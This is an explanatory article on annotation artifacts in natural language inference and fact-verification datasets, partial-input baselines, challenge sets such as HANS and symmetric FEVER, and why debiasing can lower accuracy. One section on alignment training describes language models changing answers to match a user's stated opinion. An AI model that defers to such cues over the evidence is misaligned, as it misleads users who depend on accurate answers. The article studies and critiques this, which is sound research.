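# The cost of forcing models to rely on evidence rather than shortcuts

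## Inference, fact checking and the shortcuts models learn in them

In natural language inference (NLI) and fact verification, a model judges whether one piece of text supports another. The answer should depend on both texts, but models trained on the standard datasets often get it from one alone, because the people who wrote the statements being judged left traces of the right answer in the wording. Researchers have measured this shortcut since 2018 and have tried many ways to train models not to use it. These methods often make models less accurate on the standard tests, and it is not obvious how to interpret that loss.

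### The two tasks

An NLI example pairs a premise, which is taken as true, with a hypothesis to judge. The model labels the hypothesis an entailment if it is definitely true given the premise, a contradiction if it is definitely false, and neutral if it might be either. Given the premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing," the hypothesis "Some men are playing a sport" is an entailment. "The men are playing for a trophy" would be neutral, and "The men are asleep" would be a contradiction.

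NLI appealed to researchers because the task is simple. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, argue that it requires little beyond a good representation of sentence meaning, whereas translation and dialogue also require other difficult skills. A high NLI score was therefore supposed to be fairly direct evidence of language understanding.

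In fact verification, a model checks a claim against evidence, usually from Wikipedia, and labels the claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (Bekoulis, Papagiannopoulou and Deligiannis, 2020) gives the example "Rogue appears in Canadian comic books", which is refuted by a Wikipedia sentence saying that the superhero appears in American comic books from Marvel. The review treats the task as a form of NLI that also involves search, since a full system has to find the evidence first. Most research on shortcuts skips the search and gives the model its evidence, which reduces the task to NLI with the claim as hypothesis and the evidence as premise.

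The label describes how the claim relates to the evidence, which is not quite the same as whether the claim is true. Annotators for FEVER, the main fact verification dataset, were explicitly advised not to treat a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer as refuting the claim "Shakira is Canadian", because a person can hold two citizenships and the annotators' own knowledge about Shakira should not count.

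### How researchers collected the examples

Training a model takes many labelled pairs, and few occur naturally, so researchers paid people to write them. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which used captions of photographs as premises. About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw the captions but not the photographs. For each caption they wrote three new ones: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. This produced about 570,000 pairs, split almost evenly among the three labels. For about a tenth of the pairs, including all those reserved for testing, four more workers independently chose a label, and the majority of the five votes became the official answer.

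The worker started with a label and wrote a sentence to fit it, rather than labeling an existing sentence.

Williams and colleagues used this procedure to build MultiNLI (MNLI), a corpus of 433,000 pairs, but changed the source of the premises because photo captions describe simple visible scenes. They drew on ten genres of American English, including telephone conversations, government documents, travel guides and fiction. Only five of the genres appear in the training data. The matched test set uses those five, and the mismatched test set uses the other five to test whether a model copes with unfamiliar kinds of text.

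To build *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) gave annotators random sentences from the introductions of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages and had them write claims that each stated a single fact. The annotators then altered each claim in up to six ways: rephrasing it, negating it, substituting something similar, substituting something dissimilar, making it more specific, and making it more general. In the guidelines, for example, "Barack Obama toured the UK" is negated as "Obama has never been to the UK before", and a similar substitute is "Barack Obama visited France." In a separate stage, annotators labelled each of the 185,445 resulting claims against Wikipedia and marked the sentences that supported or refuted it, if there were any. They knew which page a claim came from but not which sentence.

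In FEVER, unlike in SNLI, annotators labeled each claim after it was written and had to look for evidence. The dataset is still vulnerable to shortcuts, because many of its false claims came from people trying to turn a true sentence into a false one.

### How the wording gives the label away

A reader who knows how SNLI was built can guess the label for the hypothesis "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" without seeing its premise. The premises are photo captions, which rarely describe what someone is not doing. The hypothesis most likely contains "not" because a worker had to write something false and used negation to do it. The reader would therefore guess contradiction, which is the correct label. The premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock."

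Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, use this example and call such traces annotation artifacts. They attribute them to the habits of workers who have to write many sentences quickly. To write a sentence that must be true, a worker can make the premise vaguer, so that a dog becomes an animal and a beach becomes "outdoors". For one that might be true, the worker can add a purpose or a detail, as in the sentence where the same woman is selling her sticks "to help provide for her family". For a false one, the worker can use negation or a stock activity such as sleeping, which conflicts with nearly anything else a person in a photograph might be doing. Length is also a clue, because adding details makes a sentence longer and removing them makes it shorter.

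The instructions may have made things worse. They showed workers a caption about two dogs running through a field, with three sample answers: there are animals outdoors, some puppies are running to catch a stick, and the pets are sitting on a couch. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that this example primed workers to write about animals, the outdoors and purposes. Later work is consistent with this. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave nearly the same instructions to several large language models, which have no financial reason to rush, and the resulting hypotheses had similar traces. GPT-4's false captions, for instance, repeatedly put people in a swimming pool. Language models learn from human writing and tend to copy the examples in a prompt, so the crowd workers may still be partly responsible. But the results suggest that hiring more careful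 workers would not have been enough.

FEVER has a similar shortcut, in which negation signals that a claim is refuted. Thorne and colleagues noticed during trials that most annotators struggled to negate a claim except by inserting "not", so they redesigned the interface to highlight the word and discourage its use. Even so, *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) lists phrases such as "did not", "failed to" and "unable to" as signs of a refuted claim, and traces them to the way annotators altered true claims into false ones.

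Gururangan and colleagues stress that the fault lies in the sample as a whole, where certain wordings appear with certain labels far more often than they need to. This doesn't make any single example wrong. The statement that a woman is selling sticks does contradict the statement that she is not taking money.

### Shortcuts, and tests that reward them

A shortcut, or cue, is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not the evidence the model is meant to use. One example is negation in the hypothesis. Another is word overlap between the premise and the hypothesis. A hypothesis that repeats the premise's words is usually an entailment in these datasets, so a model can count shared words without working out who did what to whom. Training adjusts a model until its outputs agree with the labels, and it does not favour using the evidence over an easier method that agrees about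 as often.

Researchers usually test a model by measuring its accuracy on a held-out part of the dataset. This in-distribution test doesn't reveal whether the model relies on evidence or shortcuts, because the held-out examples were collected like the training data and the same shortcuts still work on them. MNLI's mismatched test set has the same problem. Its premises come from different genres, but workers wrote the hypotheses following the same three instructions.

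Exposing a shortcut requires a challenge set, a test built so that the shortcut is useless or misleading. *Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) uses several, including HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), which tests for reliance on word overlap with pairs such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor." The sentences share every content word, but the second does not follow from the first.

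Schuster and colleagues built a symmetric test set for FEVER by hand. They start, for example, with a claim that Tim Roth is an English actor and evidence that supports it. They then write a second claim and a second piece of evidence in which Roth is American. Pairing each claim with each piece of evidence gives four pairs, in which each claim is supported once and refuted once. A claim's wording therefore no longer predicts its label, so a model that looks only at claims can do no better than chance.

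Debiasing is any change to training meant to stop a model from relying on a shortcut. Its accuracy loss is how much less accurate the debiased model is, on a named test set, than a model trained the same way without debiasing. The test set matters because the same change can lower accuracy on SNLI's own test data and raise it on a challenge set.

### Two meanings of "faithful"

People often describe the aim of debiasing as faithfulness, a word with two meanings in this field. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), older work on text generation called an output faithful if the input supported it, while work on reasoning models calls an explanation faithful if it reflects the process behind the prediction.

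Evidence dependence is the meaning most relevant to NLI and fact checking. A model's answer depends on the evidence if it changes when a change in the evidence warrants it. Schuster and colleagues give a natural example, the claim "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title", which was true of the tennis player Simona Halep until she won one in July 2019. A checker that uses her Wikipedia page should reverse its verdict once the page is updated, even though the claim is unchanged.

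Researchers now make such changes deliberately. In *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) take a question about a scientific paper, edit the one fact in the paper that determines the answer, and check whether the model's answer changes to match. If the model was right before the edit and keeps its old answer, they call it evidence bypass. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) remove or alter the key fact so that the text no longer answers the question and the model should decline to answer. They count even a correct answer as a fault, since the model can only have got it from training or by luck.

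An explanation is faithful if the reason it gives matches what produced the answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They worry that a judge who consults a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend could mistake a persuasive but false explanation of that prediction for the real one.

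A model's explanation can be faithful even if the model ignored the evidence. For example, a model might output "refuted, because claims with 'never' in them are usually false" and have reached its answer that way. Another model might use the evidence properly but give a made-up rationale. Faithfulness and reliance on evidence are also tested differently. To test reliance on evidence, researchers can change a document and see whether the answer changes, which requires no access to the model's inner workings. Xu and colleagues say that their method measures behaviour and does not verify internal reasoning.

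Talk of a tradeoff between accuracy and faithfulness is ambiguous for the same reason. In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, Mehta (2026) uses the phrase for stated reasoning on school arithmetic problems, where there is no separate evidence to consult. In research on NLI and fact checking, the tradeoff concerns evidence dependence, and the worry is that a model made to rely on the premise or the evidence will get fewer answers right.

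### The puzzle

Suppose a test contains 100 hypotheses with the word "not", and 90 of them contradict their premises. A model that outputs "contradiction" whenever the word appears gets 90 right without using the premises. A second model compares each hypothesis with its premise and gets 85 right, so it scores five points lower. If a new test also has 100 hypotheses with "not" but only 50 are contradictions, the first model's score drops to 50. The second model still scores 85, provided the new pairs are no harder to compare.

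If a test set rewards the shortcut, a model that stops using it can score lower while doing the task better, which is the central difficulty in interpreting all these results. A model that compared sentences perfectly would lose no accuracy, but no such model was available to debias. Schuster and colleagues encountered the problem early, when their remedy lowered accuracy on FEVER's ordinary development data. They attributed the loss to the bias those data share with the training set.

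That explanation is reasonable, but it can excuse almost any loss. Utama and colleagues ask whether debiased models understand language better or have merely become biased in another direction. They argue that if the improvement were genuine, a debiased model should ideally keep its accuracy on the examples the original model already got right, even those that contain the shortcut. The second model in the example fails this strict standard. Because it is equally accurate on every kind of pair, it misses 13 or 14 of the contradictions that the first model got right by using the shortcut, though it makes up most of the loss on the ten exceptions. Still, their suspicion is fair, because a model could also miss those contradictions by over-correcting, avoiding the answer the shortcut favours even when that answer is right. A lower score on the ordinary test doesn't distinguish between the two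 cases. A higher score on a challenge set isn't enough by itself either, because if the shortcut is always wrong there, a model can do well by consistently avoiding the answer it favours.

### The same problem in alignment training

Developers of language models now face a similar problem in alignment training, the stage that shapes how a model behaves towards its users. Models often change an answer because a user writes something like "I believe the answer is B". Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, call text a cue if it points to an answer without giving valid evidence for it. One remedy, consistency training, teaches the model to give the same answer with or without the cue.

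A user's opinion, like the word "not" in an NLI hypothesis, does not prove an answer but may well go along with the right one, because users are sometimes right. Gupta and colleagues therefore want a remedy that makes the model resist wrong cues and still follow right ones. The training objective does not require this, since a model can satisfy it completely by ignoring every cue. The papers that introduced the four consistency methods Gupta and colleagues examine also tested them only with cues that named a wrong answer, which makes those tests a kind of challenge set. The ordinary NLI test may exaggerate the harm done by debiasing, because the shortcut usually gives the right answer on it. A test made up entirely of wrong cues can instead understate the harm, because a model that ignored users' opinions altogether would pass it.

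## What models score when the evidence is hidden

The most direct way to measure how much the wording reveals about the answer is to hide the evidence and count how many answers a classifier still gets right. Researchers call such a classifier a partial-input baseline. In NLI it receives the hypothesis without the premise (hypothesis-only), and in fact verification it receives the claim without the evidence (claim-only). These baselines have exposed large shortcuts in several popular datasets, but researchers disagree about what they show about a model that is given the whole input.

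### Building the baseline

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes four steps for building and testing a partial-input baseline. The researcher decides which part of the input to keep, removes the rest from every training and test example, trains a new model from scratch on what remains, and tests it. Training a new model is important because deleting the premises for an already trained NLI model would mainly show how that model handles an unfamiliar kind of input. A classifier trained on hypotheses alone can learn whatever in them predicts the label.

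The accuracy of a model that can't see the evidence should be compared with the accuracy of always giving the most common label, which is about a third when three labels are equally common, and with the accuracy of a model that sees the full input.

### Hypotheses without premises

Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and adjacent word pairs. Given only the hypothesis, it labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MNLI, where that baseline scores about 35%, fastText scored 53.9% on the matched test set and only slightly less, 52.3%, on the mismatched set, whose premises come from kinds of text not seen in training.

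To reach these scores, the classifier must be combining many cues that are each fairly rare, because none of the five words that Gururangan and colleagues found most strongly associated with contradiction in SNLI appears in more than 3.2% of the contradictions. Length also helps, since the median neutral hypothesis has nine words, while 60% of entailments have seven or fewer.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the test on ten NLI datasets. They used InferSent, a neural network that reads the words in order. On six of the ten, it was more accurate than always guessing the most common label. It scored 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MNLI, which showed the largest relative gains and were the only two datasets for which people had written hypotheses to fit a label. In five others, people had only judged pairs that came from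 elsewhere, and on three of these the classifier did no better than always guessing the most common label. This supports the idea that writing a hypothesis to fit a label leaves traces of that label, although Poliak and colleagues saw no consistent pattern across construction methods.

A model can also score well without the premise because many answers don't require it. Semantic Proto-Roles, for example, is a dataset of template-generated statements about whether a participant in an event had some property, such as being aware of the event. "Experts were sentient" is true and "The campaign was sentient" is false, almost regardless of what happened. Hypothesis-only InferSent scored 86.6% on this dataset, compared with 65.4% for always guessing the most common label and 80.6% for the best published result from a model with the full input.

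In FrameNet Plus, another dataset in the survey, software created many of the false hypotheses by replacing a word with one that isn't a paraphrase, which produced sentences such as "That is the way the system creations." Poliak and colleagues checked 200 hypotheses by hand. Among those the classifier had labelled correctly, 88% of the entailed hypotheses were grammatical, compared with only 20% of the others. The classifier had probably learned that bad grammar means "not entailed".

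Poliak and colleagues distinguish knowledge about the world from such statistical accidents. A model that knows campaigns aren't sentient does understand something about language, even if it isn't inferring anything from a premise. But whether an answer comes from sound knowledge or from a crowd worker's habit, it doesn't depend on the evidence if it's based on the hypothesis alone, because it won't change when the premise does.

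Stronger classifiers score only slightly higher on SNLI's hypotheses alone. Feng and colleagues got 70.1% with BERT, a language model Google trained on a large body of text and released in 2018, only three points above fastText. Most of the information about the label in the hypotheses must therefore be in individual words and word pairs. Researchers are still finding the same words. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), the top contradiction cues for a hypothesis-only model are "not", "nobody", "no" and "never".

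### Hypotheses that language models wrote

The scores are much higher when language models write the hypotheses. Proebsting and Poliak had GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral write new hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises, then trained hypothesis-only BERT classifiers on them. The classifiers scored between 86% and 96%, compared with 72% for one trained on the human-written hypotheses.

The difference comes largely from repetition. The word "swimming" occurs about 16,000 times in GPT-4's roughly 134,000 training hypotheses, and a hypothesis that contains it is a contradiction 92% of the time. A simple classifier limited to looking for ten words scored above 60% on each model's data, but on human-written data it did hardly better than guessing the most common label. One likely reason for the repetition is that the models handled each premise in a separate prompt, so they couldn't follow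 the advice crowd workers received not to reuse sentences.

Labeling errors don't explain the scores. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 examples from each source and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, slightly more than the 92.7% for SNLI. The classifier trained on human hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses and 72% on human ones, so GPT-4 seems to have produced a stronger version of the same cues. All three models date from 2023, and newer ones may repeat themselves less.

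### Claims without evidence

Schuster and colleagues trained BERT to label FEVER claims without seeing any evidence. It scored 61.7% on the development set, where guessing would score 33.3% because the three labels are equally common. NSMN, a leading system in the FEVER competition, scored 69.7% with evidence, so seeing the evidence seemed to add only eight points.

To find the phrases responsible, Schuster and colleagues ranked every pair of adjacent words (bigram) by local mutual information, or LMI. For a bigram *w* and a label *l*, the formula is:

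LMI(*w*, *l*) = p(*w*, *l*) × log( p(*l* | *w*) / p(*l*) )

Here p(*w*, *l*) is the share of all bigram occurrences in the dataset that are *w* in a claim with label *l*. The fraction compares how often claims containing *w* have label *l* with how often all claims do. Ranking by p(*l* | *w*) alone would favour rare phrases, since a bigram that appears only once, in a refuted claim, scores 1.0 for that label. Multiplying by p(*w*, *l*) ranks such bigrams lower.

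The bigram "did not" has the highest LMI for refuted claims. Refuted claims make up 29,775 of the 145,449 training claims, so p(refuted) is about 0.205. Of the claims with "did not", 83% are refuted. The ratio is 0.83 / 0.205, or about 4.05, and its natural logarithm is 1.40. Schuster and colleagues report an LMI of 1,478 millionths. Dividing this by 1.40 gives a p(*w*, *l*) of about 1,056 millionths, so roughly one in every 950 bigrams in the training claims is a "did not" in a refuted claim.

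Because of the logarithm, phrases that are equally common in refuted claims can have different LMI scores. By the same arithmetic, "yet to" and "to be" appear in refuted claims about equally often. But 90% of claims with "yet to" are refuted, compared with 50% of claims with "to be", so "yet to" scores 721 millionths and "to be" scores 438.

Most of the top-ranked phrases predict the label just as well on the development set, where 96% of claims with "failed to" are refuted. That proportion is higher than in training partly because a third of the development claims are refuted, compared with a fifth of the training claims. Phrases such as "at least" and "person who" also signal supported claims, but these carry over to the development set less reliably.

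A claim-only model might also do well by using facts learned in training. Someone who knows that Tim Roth is English can judge a claim about his nationality without consulting Wikipedia. BERT is a poor model for testing this because its training included Wikipedia, so Schuster and colleagues used InferSent. InferSent represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and embeddings learned from large amounts of text contain some information about the world. It scored 57.3% with such embeddings and 54.1%, still 21 points above chance, with random numbers in their place.

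So knowledge from the embeddings accounts for about three of the 24 points that InferSent gained over guessing. The test can't show how much of BERT's 61.7% comes from Wikipedia, and this would be even harder to determine for a large language model, which stores far more facts. But it shows that a model can achieve most of this gain without outside knowledge.

Thorne and Vlachos (2020), in *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, compared claim-only and full-input versions of RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained relative of BERT, on three fact-checking datasets:

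| Dataset | Claim only | Claim and second text |
|---|---|---|
| Liar-Plus | 28.7% | 20.5% |
| Liar-Plus, true or false only | 72.6% | 70.5% |
| MultiFC | 46.0% | 44.8% |
| FEVER | 61.5% | 88.9% |
| FEVER, supported or refuted only | 79.1% | 92.2% |

The datasets have different labels, so scores are comparable only within a row. On Liar-Plus and MultiFC, which collect claims about real events, the model did better without the second text. Thorne and Vlachos explain that this text isn't really evidence for or against the claim, so it gives the model more to read without helping it decide. They attribute the claim-only scores on these datasets to political viewpoints in the claims, and consider FEVER's bias more of a problem because it comes from annotators' mental shortcuts. But Liar-Plus and MultiFC look worse for measuring evidence dependence, because a model can't learn to rely on evidence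 that doesn't settle anything.

In the FEVER row, RoBERTa's claim-only score is almost the same as the one Schuster and colleagues reported for BERT, but the full input adds 27 points instead of eight. A narrow gap between a claim-only baseline and a full system may therefore be due as much to the weakness of the system as to the dataset.

### Does a model with the evidence use the shortcut?

All the partial-input scores so far come from classifiers that could use only the shortcut. A model trained on both texts might use the same cues, or it might learn to compare the texts and rely little on the cues.

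Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI and MNLI test sets into easy examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. They then tested three full-input models on each part. The best, DIIN, scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MNLI's matched set, it scored 87.6% and 64.1%. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts.

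The split can't establish that conclusion, though it is plausible. The hypothesis-only fastText classifier gets every hard example wrong by definition, so a model that scores 72.7% on them must be using something the classifier missed, most likely the premise. Hard examples may also be more difficult for reasons unrelated to shortcuts, such as ambiguous wording, so even a model that always compared the two sentences could do worse on them.

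McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, took a more direct approach and wrote examples on which a suspected shortcut fails. Their test set is HANS, and the shortcut is word overlap. A hypothesis-only baseline can't detect this one, since nobody can tell which words two sentences share by looking at one of them. HANS covers three versions of the shortcut, each with 5,000 pairs in which it gives the right answer and 5,000 in which it doesn't. Software generated the pairs from templates, and a model has only to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, so chance is 50%. McCoy and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI, where it scored 84%, and then ran it on HANS:

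| What the model assumes a premise entails | Pair for which this is wrong | BERT, assumption right | BERT, assumption wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything made from its words | "The doctors visited the lawyer" / "The lawyer visited the doctors" | 95% | 16% |
| Any unbroken run of its words | "The senator near the lawyer danced" / "The lawyer danced" | 99% | 4% |
| Any complete phrase or clause in it | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" / "The actor slept" | 98% | 16% |

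BERT answered "entailment" almost every time. The sentences are somewhat harder than MNLI's, and crowd workers averaged 76% on them, compared with 92% on MNLI. But the workers did about equally well whether the right answer was entailment (75%) or not (77%), so difficulty alone wouldn't make BERT score so differently on the two kinds of example.

MNLI has few examples that would teach a model not to treat word overlap as a sign of entailment. McCoy and colleagues counted the training examples in which the hypothesis uses only words from the premise. The hypothesis is entailed in 2,158 of them and not entailed in 261. About half of the 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle those with a separate rule about negation and keep relying on overlap for the rest.

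When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to BERT's training data, it became nearly perfect on HANS, but it hadn't always learned the general lesson. In one experiment, they left certain sentence types out of the extra training, including passive sentences with a correct paraphrase ("The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors"). BERT's score on these passive pairs fell from 100% before the extra training to 0% afterwards. It had over-corrected, probably because the only passives in the new examples were ones where the answer was "not entailed".

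### The symmetric test for FEVER

Schuster and colleagues built a symmetric test set in which the claim's wording doesn't predict the label. They turned each of 239 FEVER pairs into four, for 956 in all. Two people relabelled a sample of 285 pairs and agreed with the intended label 94% of the time.

BERT, trained on FEVER and given the evidence, scored 86.2% on the supported and refuted claims in the ordinary development set, but 58.3% on the new test. NSMN fell from 81.8% to 58.7%. A model that ignored the evidence would score exactly 50% on a complete set of four, so these results suggest that the models used the evidence much less than their ordinary scores implied.

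The exact size of the fall is hard to interpret. Schuster and colleagues took all 239 original pairs from those NSMN had labelled correctly, because they wanted to measure the drop on the new pairs without making the test hard for other reasons. This rules out the explanation that the original claims were simply too difficult. But it also selects claims for which NSMN's usual methods, including any reliance on wording, gave the right label, so claims with misleading wording were less likely to be included.

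The benchmark of 50% may be wrong too. The results table describes the scores as covering the generated pairs. If they exclude the 239 original pairs, a claim-only model that got an original pair right would get only one of the three new pairs right, because it gives a claim the same answer even when the evidence is reversed. A score of 58.3% would then reflect rather more use of the evidence than it seems to.

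The errors may also have a second cause. The new evidence is often false, such as a sentence stating that the basketball player Magic Johnson played for the Giants and no other team. A model that had learned the facts from Wikipedia might answer from those facts instead, even if it did not rely on give-away phrases. It would still be failing to follow the evidence, but the fix might be different.

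Thorne and Vlachos later tested models on a larger release of the symmetric data, with 1,420 pairs. Before any debiasing, their BERT scored 74.8% and their RoBERTa 78.3%, compared with about 87% and 88% on ordinary FEVER. BERT's drop was about 12 points, instead of the earlier 28. Differences in the test pairs or the training could explain the smaller drop, but either way, 58.3% isn't a fixed score for BERT on symmetric data.

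### Changing the premise

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, argue that researchers had been too quick to dismiss models trained on flawed datasets. They compare such a model to a person learning a task from examples that make cheating possible. A person who never sees the premises can only cheat, but one who sees all the material may learn to do the task properly.

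The researchers trained RoBERTa on SNLI twice, once with full examples and once with only the hypotheses. The full version scored 91% and the hypothesis-only version 70%. They then chose examples that looked especially likely to contain a shortcut, because either the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had got them right, and rewrote the premises by hand to change the correct label. In one example, the hypothesis says a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise has her walking the ox in a lush green field, which contradicts the hypothesis. In the new premise, she sits on an ox that is carrying her through the Sahara, which entails it. Because the hypothesis is unchanged, any cue in it now points to the wrong answer.

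There were 600 edited examples. Half came from SNLI, with 50 for each possible change of label. On these, the full model's accuracy was:

| Original label | Now entailment | Now neutral | Now contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

The other 300 came from a related task, in which the model decides whether new information makes a hypothesis more or less likely. The model scored about 75% on these, compared with 50% for guessing.

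Srikanth and Rudinger describe the results as consistently above 70% and conclude that the models do use the premise. Their general conclusion is well supported, because a model that used only the hypothesis would have failed most of these examples. A simple word-counting model given both texts scored just 16% on the SNLI half, so the edits hadn't introduced a trivial new cue.

The 42% figure is imprecise because it comes from only 50 examples, but it is too far below the others to be an accident of sampling. Neutral hypotheses in SNLI tend to contain an added purpose or detail, and the model may have learned to treat such details as unsupported even when the new premise supports them. These edits may also have been harder, since a premise has to establish every part of a hypothesis to entail it. Srikanth and Rudinger didn't test similar rewrites that left the label unchanged, which would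 have helped to distinguish these explanations. Such a test would also have helped to explain the general fall from 91% to an average of 73% on the SNLI edits.

These results don't really contradict HANS. The edits usually change what the premise is about, such as by moving the girl from a field to a desert. A model could associate "Sahara" with "desert" without tracking who does what to whom, which is the skill HANS tests. RoBERTa is also a stronger model than BERT, and the two experiments used different training data. Together, the experiments suggest that a model's predictions can depend on the evidence even when the model uses it badly.

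### When a baseline finds nothing

Although a high partial-input score is a warning of shortcuts, a low score doesn't prove that a dataset is free of them. Feng and colleagues constructed two variants of SNLI to show why.

In one, they copied each example three times, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with the name of that label. A hypothesis-only model sees the same sentence with three conflicting labels and can't beat chance. A model that sees the premise can simply read off the answer. A premise-only baseline would reveal this trick at once, so in the other variant they split the giveaway between the two texts. They put one of three code words (A, C or E) in the premise and one of three others (B, D or F) in the hypothesis:

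| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in the premise** | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| **C in the premise** | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| **E in the premise** | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each code word appears with every label equally often, so neither half of the input predicts the label by itself, but the two code words together determine it exactly. A model could get a perfect score by memorising nine combinations and ignoring the rest of the sentences.

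Nobody would build a dataset like this, so Feng and colleagues also looked for the effect in the real SNLI. They gave a hypothesis-only BERT one extra word, the last noun of the premise. Its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, which means it solved about 15% of the examples that had been hard for it. In one of these, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the extra word was "camera". A camera doesn't rule out crying, but children in photo captions often smile at the camera, and the training data contain several such captions paired with a false hypothesis about a crying child. Not everyone would call this cheating, since the word is a reasonable clue to the scene, but the answer is still a guess from association rather than an inference from what the premise states.

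This limits what a dataset's creators can claim. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which introduces an NLI dataset about Southeast Asian culture, reports hypothesis-only scores of 21% to 29% for two versions of Google's Gemma model, and concludes that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts and forces models to reason over both sentences. The claim about reasoning doesn't follow, for the reason Feng and colleagues give. The claim about artifacts is also uncertain, because the scores are F1 scores, which average performance across labels and penalise a model for neglecting some of them. If the three labels are equally common, a model that always gives the same answer has an accuracy of 33.3% but an average F1 of 16.7%. Scores in the twenties could therefore come from a model that mostly gives one label when the premise is missing. A classifier trained on the hypotheses, as the standard recipe requires,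 might still find cues in them.

Shortcuts can also be in the evidence, for example in the text paired with claims labelled "not enough information". No evidence settles these claims, so a dataset's creators have to decide what to show the model instead. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) compared several choices using scientific claims from the SciFact dataset. They kept the claims the same and varied only the text shown with those that had this label.

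When that text was a fixed placeholder, a model called DeBERTa learned to recognise the label perfectly, as long as the test used the placeholder too. On 54 claims paired with related text that human judges had confirmed didn't settle them, it never recognised the label and gave it an average probability of 1.3%. Training with text on unrelated topics raised the share of these claims it labelled correctly to 22%, and training with related but insufficient text raised it to between 68% and 69%.

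A claim-only baseline would miss all of this. An evidence-only baseline should easily detect the placeholder, but it might well miss the mismatch of topics, which, like the code words, requires comparing the claim with the evidence. FEVER may have a milder form of the problem, because Thorne and Vlachos also had to supply evidence for its "not enough information" claims and used random sentences from the closest Wikipedia page. Some of RoBERTa's 88.9% could come from recognising such sentences, which may partly explain why the full input seems so valuable on FEVER.

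### What the baseline can establish

A high partial-input score means that a model can get a similar test score on that dataset without using the evidence. Poliak and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a hypothesis-only version alongside every new NLI model. They also consider it a better baseline than always guessing the most common label. A system that scores 72% on SNLI beats the most common label (34%) by 38 points, but beats the hypothesis-only model (69%) by only 3.

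The baseline also suggests a minimum for how often a full-input model needs the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger's full-input model got 91% of SNLI examples right, and their hypothesis-only model got 70%. So on at least 21 of every 100 examples, the full-input model was right where the hypothesis-only model was wrong, and it presumably needed something from the premise. For its other correct answers, the shortcut and the evidence lead to the same answer, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model used one or both. We therefore can't conclude that 70 of the 91 points come from the shortcut, or that a model deprived of it would lose them.

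To find out whether a model used the evidence or a shortcut, someone has to change the evidence, keep the claim fixed, and see whether the answer changes. HANS instead supplies new pairs on which a particular shortcut fails, so it can show that a model behaves as if it uses that shortcut, but it doesn't test for others. The edited premises and the symmetric test come closer to testing directly whether a model depends on the evidence, although each covers only the kinds of change people thought to write.

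The choice of changes matters even more once someone has tried to debias the model. In Srikanth and Rudinger's set, the new label always differs from the hypothesis's original one, so a model that had learned to distrust the hypothesis's usual label would have an advantage. HANS and the symmetric test also include pairs on which the shortcut gives the right answer. McCoy and colleagues saw BERT's accuracy on passive sentences fall from 100% to 0% only because they had kept testing the cases it used to get right.

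## Why forbidding a shortcut can lower accuracy

A debiased model can lose accuracy for at least four reasons. The shortcut may raise scores on the test, as in the earlier example of hypotheses with the word "not". The shortcut may also carry real information the model needs when the evidence is incomplete. The debiasing method may discard training examples that would have taught the model to use the evidence, or the model may over-correct.

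If the test rewards the shortcut, forbidding it lowers the model's score without reducing its ability to do the task. Discarding training examples and over-correcting make the model worse at the task. So does removing a cue that makes up for missing evidence, but only if the cue still works where people use the model.

### How much a cue adds to the evidence

If performance is measured by log loss, the value of a cue can be calculated exactly. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to the correct label. A model that gave the correct label a probability of 90% has a loss of 0.15 bits, and one that gave it 1% has a loss of 6.6 bits.

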